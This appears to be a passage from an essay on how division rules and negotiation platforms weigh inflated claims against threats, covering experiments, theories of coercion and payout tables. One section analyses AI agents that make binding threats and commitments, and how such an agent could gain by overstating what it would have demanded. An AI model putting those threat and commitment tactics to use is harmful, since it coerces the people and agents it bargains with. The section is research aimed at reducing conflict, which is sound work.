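| | Free negotiation | Option of a final offer | Final offer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Better performer's average share in agreements | 55% | 60% | 64% |
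| Failed negotiations | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| What better performers considered fair for themselves | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| What weaker performers considered fair for the better performer | 56% | 59% | 57% |

The power to commit got the better performers a larger share, but had little effect on what either side considered fair. In the first two versions, it didn't change the opening offers either. The difference came from the weaker performers' replies to those offers, which proposed 45 percent for the better performers under free negotiation and 54 percent when the better performers could make a final offer. Only three better performers used that option, so most of its effect came from the possibility that they might use it.

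A purely self-interested recipient would accept almost any final offer, but nearly all the agreements gave the better performer between 50 and 75 percent. The competing standards seem to have limited what commitment could achieve. If so, a false standard becomes more useful, because someone who persuades others that the old split was 90–10 may be able to insist on more than 75 percent. The experiment doesn't test this, because all the participants knew the past salaries. The third version also removed communication, so its higher shares may not be entirely due to the final offer.

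### Telling a threat from the enforcement of a debt

Someone who threatens a lawsuit may be enforcing a debt rather than extorting money. Suppose Ben holds the whole 100, and Ann says she will sue unless he pays her 40. The suit would cost her 10 and him 60. She is enforcing a debt if he owes her the 40 and extorting him if he owes her nothing, but her words and the harm she can do are the same in both cases.

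In *extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong bases the distinction on a default, which is what would have happened without the threat. In his model, a threat counts as extortion if giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default, and carrying it out would leave both sides worse off. If Ben owes Ann 40, he ends up with 60 whether he gives in or the default happens, so her threat is not extortion. If he owes her nothing, the default leaves him with 100 and giving in leaves him with 60.

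People who disagree about the default will also disagree about who is threatening whom. In Armstrong's example, a company wants to cut pay. The union says the default is the decent pay the company has always offered, while the managers say the default is that the company makes a profit, which in a declining industry means lower pay. Similarly, a photographer who sells compromising pictures back to the couple in them is a blackmailer if he followed them around. If they happened to walk into his shot, he can say he is charging for the favour of not publishing the pictures.

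Robert Nozick dealt with the same problem in a 1969 article on coercion. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, Nozick distinguished two baselines for judging a proposal, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. In his best-known example, a man beats his slave every morning, and one day offers not to beat him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

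Sometimes the recipient prefers the normal course of events to the morally required one. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses Nozick's case of a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 but now also demands that the addict do something unpleasant. Morally, the dealer shouldn't sell drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual sale to no sale, so Nozick treats the new condition as a threat.

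Nozick's test is hard to apply when both sides make proposals, because they may prefer different baselines. In Bolton and Karagözoğlu's experiment, the better performer would prefer the old 75–25 split as the baseline, and the weaker performer would prefer an equal split. A 60–40 split is worse for each of them than their preferred baseline, so each could call it a threat. The test also runs into difficulty when what normally happens changes. According to the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objects that a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

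If the baseline is what each party deserves, an inflated claim can disguise a threat. Ann might convince a mediator that Ben owes her 90, then demand 70 and appear generous. Conversely, Ben can deny a real debt and call her lawsuit extortion. Kiener notes that critics accuse moral definitions of coercion of being circular, and a platform that tried to ban threats would face the same difficulty. To tell whether Ann was threatening Ben, it would first have to know what he owes her, which is what they are arguing about.

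Some threats are easier to recognise. Kiener describes the view that a lawful act becomes illegitimate when someone attaches it to an unrelated demand, for example by threatening to report a person's crimes unless they join a clinical trial. If Ann threatens to report Ben's tax fraud unless he gives her 60, a platform can penalise her without knowing how much he owes her. A threat to sue over the debt itself is harder to judge. Armstrong also argues that picking some default matters more than picking the right one, because people can adjust their expectations once they know the default.

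### AI agents that can commit themselves

AI agents may be able to make commitments that people can't, for example by handing a negotiation to a program that the other side can inspect. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how they might use this ability to divide a resource. Each agent tells the other what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. The agents divide the resource if their demands are compatible, but if they commit to incompatible demands, each does what it said it would.

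In the model, an inflated demand therefore makes the agents more likely to fail to agree, while a threat determines what happens if they fail. If Ann and Ben both lock in demands of 60, they lose 40 if each walks away, but the full 100 if each has also committed to suing.

The agents can also make conditional commitments. Ann's program might demand everything if it can prove that Ben's will eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if necessary. Before the talks, each agent chooses what to commit to, what to learn about the other's commitments, and how long to think first, and it may refuse to receive messages. Suppose Ben would commit to a high demand only if he thought it would influence Ann. She might then cut off communication until her own commitment is ready, but Ben has the same incentive, so they may end up with incompatible commitments.

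DiGiovanni describes a similar accident in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, but verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may find out too late to change course. Neither has lied, and each would have been better off if at least one had waited.

The model assumes that the agents have no private information, so it doesn't cover forged invoices or invented debts. DiGiovanni generally expects private information to make little qualitative difference to which remedies for AI conflict are most promising. That may be right for preventing wars, but when claims decide how something is divided, private information about entitlements makes inflation possible. For example, a program can prove that it will never accept less than 60, but this doesn't show that its client is owed that much.

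The agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One kind is simulated conflict. The agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If Ann and Ben would otherwise sue each other and end up with 5 and −5, they could agree to divide the 100 into 55 for Ann and 45 for Ben, which keeps Ann 10 ahead.

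Another kind is a surrogate goal. Ben could design his agent to care slightly more about some new goal than about what he values. Anyone threatening the agent will then target the new goal. The agent concedes as much as it would have before, but if someone carries out the threat, Ben loses nothing that matters to him.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons for favouring these methods. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, and their bargaining power stays the same because each makes the same demands as before. Higher demands could make conflict more likely, and lower ones could make an agent easier to exploit. The drawback is that agents can still gain by making threats. In the simulated lawsuit, Ann gets 55 instead of the 50 she would have had if neither side could sue.

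Safe Pareto improvements also can't simply take away the gains from false claims. If Ann gets 60 by lying and would get 30 by telling the truth, any reform that makes her tell the truth leaves her worse off unless she gets something in return. Safe Pareto improvements could still reduce waste where both sides spend money supporting their claims, since Ann and Ben could agree to keep the same division and save the expense.

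Making failure less harmful can also encourage parties to hold out. Suppose Ann and Ben have both demanded 60, as in the example based on Crawford's model, and simulated conflict raises what each gets after a failure from 30 to 45. If they held out as often as before, each would average 48.75 instead of 45. But each now does better by holding out, whatever the other does. Holding out brings 45 rather than 40 if the other holds out, and 60 rather than 50 if the other backs down. Both therefore always hold out and get 45 each, which is what they averaged before.

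DiGiovanni considers two conditions to prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60 whether or not Ben takes part meets the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it known he would refuse. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition agents need.

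Both conditions refer to a demand that the agent never made. Ben has to find out what Ann's agent would have demanded in other circumstances, and her agent gains if he overestimates it. This is much like finding out what the trader really owed her, but the evidence is in a program instead of a ledger. The existing proof that agents will choose safe Pareto improvements assumes they can verify such hypothetical behaviour precisely.

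The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists the temptation to make higher demands as one of three obstacles to these improvements. The other two are that an agent may refuse to take part in order to appear aggressive, and that the agents may each insist on a different improvement. DiGiovanni reports an informal impression, not a measured result, that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject even with a lot of background material.

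### When each problem is larger

Which problem is smaller depends mostly on how much the parties can harm each other and what they can prove. Suppose proof costs 0.1 per unit, so Ann and Ben spend 12 of their 100 proving honest claims. If both can threaten to sue, failed talks waste 100, so threats waste as much as proof if talks fail 12 percent of the time. If Ann could do 1,000 worth of damage at no cost to herself, threats would waste as much as proof at a failure rate of just over 1 percent.

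Inflated claims are the larger problem when parties can do little more than refuse a deal. On a platform where software agents can only exchange messages and collect awards, the most Ben can lose from a threat is his gain from the deal. If the platform also has no reliable records and anyone can open more accounts, false claims will affect almost every division. As the number of claimants grows, false claims become harder to deter and each victim gains less by exposing them.

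Threats are the larger problem when parties have weapons or control something that others depend on, such as a power grid. A country that can destroy more than a disputed territory is worth can demand more than the territory, whereas inventing a historical right to the land could gain it only the land. Good records widen this difference, because they make false claims easier to expose but don't protect anyone from a weapon. The difference also grows when many potential victims can see what happens to anyone who refuses.

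Threats are the bigger worry in the worst case, because the size of the estate limits neither the transfers nor the damage. In everyday commercial disputes under a functioning legal system, false claims and the cost of guarding against them may well add up to a larger problem. This is a judgment based on the formulas and examples, since nobody has measured both in the same negotiations.

### Checking the claims and fixing the fallback

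A designer may not have to choose between rewarding claims and rewarding threats. The table shows what Ann receives under several designs if Ben honestly claims 80 and makes no threat. Ann's false claim is 100, and carrying out her threat would leave Ben 300 worse off and her no worse off. A "fixed fallback" means the rule uses the 30 that each would have had before any threat.

| Design | Ann is honest | False claim | Threat | Both |
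|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, actual fallback | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Contested garment, unchecked claims | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Contested garment, checked claims | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chun and Thomson, unchecked claims, actual fallback | 36.7 | 53.3 | 39.4 | 86.7 |
| Chun and Thomson, checked claims, actual fallback | 36.7 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Chun and Thomson, checked claims, fixed fallback | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |

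Under Chun and Thomson's solution with unchecked claims, the false claim alone gains Ann 16.7 and the threat alone gains her 2.8, but together they gain her 50. A threat brings what she gets closer to her claim, so it is worth much more when the claim is false. Checking claims therefore also removes most of the reward for threats.

The two designs that reward neither tactic assume that the checks never fail and that Ann can't put pressure on Ben outside the procedure. She might threaten to harm him unless he claims less than the trader owed him. Under the contested garment rule with checked claims, this gains her at most 10, because she can't receive more than her full claim of 40. She gets that much if Ben cuts his claim from 80 to 60, since the estate then covers both claims. But she could also threaten him into privately handing over his 70 after the division. A division rule can't prevent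 that, so someone has to be able to trace the payment and reverse it.

A party may also refuse to take part if the rule gives it less than it could get elsewhere. If Ann could get 45 without a deal, she would turn down her award of 30 under the contested garment rule. The designer could guarantee each party at least its own real fallback. This wouldn't reward Ann for threatening Ben, because making his fallback worse doesn't improve hers. But it would reward her for overstating her own fallback, so the platform would have to check that too.

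The same weakness affects Chun and Thomson's solution with a fixed fallback. If Ann falsely says that she would have 38 without a deal, her award rises from 36.7 to 39.2, even though her claim of 40 is proven. The gain is small only because her claim limits it. If the parties know in advance which date will fix the fallback, they also have a reason to arm before it. Using a date before anyone could foresee the dispute avoids this, but the records may then be outdated.

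Instead of choosing a date, a designer could ignore threats that a party would not want to carry out, or use Diffractor's ROSE value. Both methods require the designer to know the parties' preferences, and the parties can misreport them.

Ann and Ben also have to pay for the checks, and at 0.25 per unit, honest proof costs them 30. If they bargain without proof and both threaten to sue, they lose 100 when talks fail and nothing when they settle. Judged by their total payoff, the checks are worth paying for only if talks would otherwise fail at least 30 percent of the time. If signed records cut the cost of proof to 0.02 per unit, Ann and Ben spend 2.4, and that threshold falls to 2.4 percent. Each falsely claimed unit must still cost half a unit, though, or Ann will go back to claiming 100.

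Finally, Ann needs some way to collect what Ben owes her. If the platform forbids her to threaten a lawsuit, it has to enforce the debt itself, for example by holding the estate and paying out the awards. It then no longer has to decide whether her lawsuit is extortion. But the platform will also enforce a false claim that passes the checks, and Ben can't stop the payment by refusing to sign.
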